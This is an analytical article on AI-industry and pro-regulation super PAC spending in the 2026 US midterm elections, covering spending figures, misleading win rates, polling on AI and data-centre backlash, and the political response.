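| General election, to 26 October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million | $8.5 million |
| Sum of the two | $34.8 million | $24.4 million | $59.2 million |
| Total reported after the election | $54 million | $63 million | $117 million |

Public First's primary figure is rough because it comes from subtracting TechCrunch's number for Leading the Future from The Intercept's total for both networks.

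Several things could explain the $58 million gap. Direct spending excludes staff, non-profits' issue advertisements and donations to other committees, such as the $3 million that Public First gave to one supporting Scott Wiener. It also excludes state races and the campaign's last week. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. The filings are the better guide to pressure on congressional candidates, while the larger figures may better reflect the effort to change public opinion.

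Fundraising claims need the same caution. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million. The difference could be money that donors had only promised or had given to other parts of the network.

Even the larger totals are modest by the standards of 2026. Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

### Why the win rates mislead

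Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them won, with two races not yet called. Public First backed 17, and 10 won. On these numbers the industry's network did far better, with a win rate of 85 per cent against 59 per cent.

But a committee can get a high win rate by choosing candidates who were going to win. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 38 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates were in safe seats, with a 98 per cent chance each, and the other 10 were in even races. If the spending had no effect at all, the expected number of winners would be

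38 × 0.98 + 10 × 0.50 = 42.2

That is about one more than it got. Suppose the money worked well and raised the chance of winning each even race from 50 to 60 per cent. The expected total would rise to 43.2. Luck alone would typically move the total by nearly two in either direction, so nobody could detect this effect by counting winners.

The network's actions were close to this calculation. According to The Intercept's analysis, only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing WIRED, reports that most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost.

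Its largest spending in the general election was on Darline Graham, a Republican who had taken over her late brother Lindsey's Senate seat in South Carolina in July. American Mission and a linked committee, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million on her. Graham had said in a debate that "we need to build data centers", and a Democratic group ran an advertisement claiming that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign" (Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms*). She lost with 46.5 per cent of the vote in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. The industry's money clearly gave her opponents a line of attack, but whether it caused her defeat is much less clear.

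Party explains the results better than AI money does. American Mission also backed the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and both lost. Leading the Future's Democratic arm backed Jared Moskowitz in a hard-fought Florida district, and he won. If voters had mainly been punishing candidates for taking the industry's money, Moskowitz should have suffered too. Public First, on the opposing side, also did better with its Democrats than with its Republicans, several of whom lost. Democrats won at least 259 House seats, and a swing that large would outweigh the effect of a few hundred thousand dollars of advertising.

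Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI discrimination law, both won House seats with Public First's help. Rutinel made his record on AI central to his campaign in a swing district, so his victory shows that the record didn't prevent him from winning, though not that it was the reason he won.

A winning candidate may also disappoint the group that backed them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, and Donalds publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Public First had also run advertisements for him. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main Democrats Leading the Future backed, called for "federal guardrails".

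### What voters were angry about

In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor (23 per cent) or a major factor (33 per cent) in their vote for Congress. Two-thirds expected AI to do society more harm than good. The issue appears minor in other polls.

| Poll | What it measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NBC exit poll, November | Importance of AI and data centres to the vote | Crucial or major for 56% |
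| CBS exit poll, November | Importance of data centres to the vote | Major for over half, but not the top issue |
| Blue Rose Research, by June | Importance of AI among 39 issues | 29th |
| Marquette, Wisconsin, before the election | Top concerns | Below cost of living, immigration and the economy |

Rogelberg reports the Blue Rose result, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* gives the second exit poll, and The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites the Wisconsin one.

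These results are compatible. A voter can call ten issues "major" but has to choose among them in a ranking. Naming AI in a question also reminds voters of an issue they might not have raised themselves. Timing matters too, since Blue Rose polled voters before the summer's break-ins and found that AI had gained importance faster than any other issue. The best reading is that AI had become a common secondary concern. The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins* reports that voters put the economy first and the state of democracy second.

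NBC's question combined AI with data centres, but in the same poll 76 per cent opposed a new data centre in their community. Voters also approved 40 of the 41 local restrictions on data centres in a count by Ballotpedia and CNBC. Other trackers give different totals because they define the measures differently or stopped counting earlier.

Opposition to data centres had little to do with catastrophic risk. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* presents an August survey that asked 1,000 adults open-ended questions about data centres. Twenty-eight per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Thirteen per cent expressed a general distrust of AI or its industry, and even that group included people with many concerns other than frontier models.

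Answers to open-ended poll questions may miss some of the concern about AI, because people may direct it at data centres, one of the few parts of the industry they can see. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, that data centres represent fears of losing jobs to AI and of rising energy prices. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) also treats them as a proxy for wider anxiety. But a town's ban on a data centre doesn't make a developer test its models, and the developer can build elsewhere.

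The August survey found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences. This suggests that the issue may have influenced votes, but voters who had already turned against Trump may have turned against the data centres he was promoting. CBS found that most Republicans also opposed a local data centre and still voted Republican. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas switched sides and announced a halt to new permits, but lost. His opponent called the halt a pause "in name only". Voters may not have believed Abbott, or they may have had other reasons to remove him.

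### Whether the money protected the industry

Some evidence suggests that the spending itself had become unpopular. Arab48 reports a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, in which about three-quarters said that support from AI committees would make them less likely to back a candidate. This overstates how many votes a candidate would lose, because few voters know who paid for an advertisement about pharmaceutical companies, and people readily tell a pollster that they dislike corporate money.

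The Intercept attributes the AI networks' withdrawal from the general election to public anger. Caution is a plausible explanation, because Leading the Future still had about $34 million in late October and Fairshake had spent heavily in contested general elections in 2024, including against Sherrod Brown in Ohio. (Brown won an Ohio Senate seat in 2026 after campaigning against data centres.) Leading the Future told TechCrunch that primaries are better value. But Public First also mostly stayed out of the general election, even though it had much less to fear from voters who wanted regulation.

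The money brought in new opponents, including Public First and Guardrails Alliance, which formed to counter Leading the Future. In September, Greg Brockman decided to withhold his second $25 million after OpenAI employees protested over the Bores race. In mid-October Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. Schattschneider expected the losing side to widen a conflict, which fits Leading the Future's appearance the month after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws. Kovacevich instead blames Anthropic's earlier support for state bills. On either account, a dispute among companies and specialists had become a public fight by mid-2026.

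People were already angry about electricity bills, jobs and construction near their homes, and Democrats were winning with promises to limit AI in November 2025, before Leading the Future had run any candidate advertisements. The super PACs therefore did not cause the wider backlash, but their spending gave angry people someone convenient to blame. The spending looks like poor value as protection for the industry, since its only clear success was in a primary that the favourite won.

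Leading the Future may still get what it needs from Congress. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", and Democrats will have fewer than that. A few senators grateful for the group's support could help block a bill. But the 60-vote rule protected the industry before it had a super PAC, so a blocked bill wouldn't show that the $54 million worked.

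In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. According to Lau and colleagues, more than two dozen members had joined by 1 December. They plan to help write AI bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. A caucus can't advance a bill by itself, and joining one requires almost nothing of a member. Still, these members publicly associated themselves with AI safety after a year in which the industry tried to make the subject dangerous for politicians.
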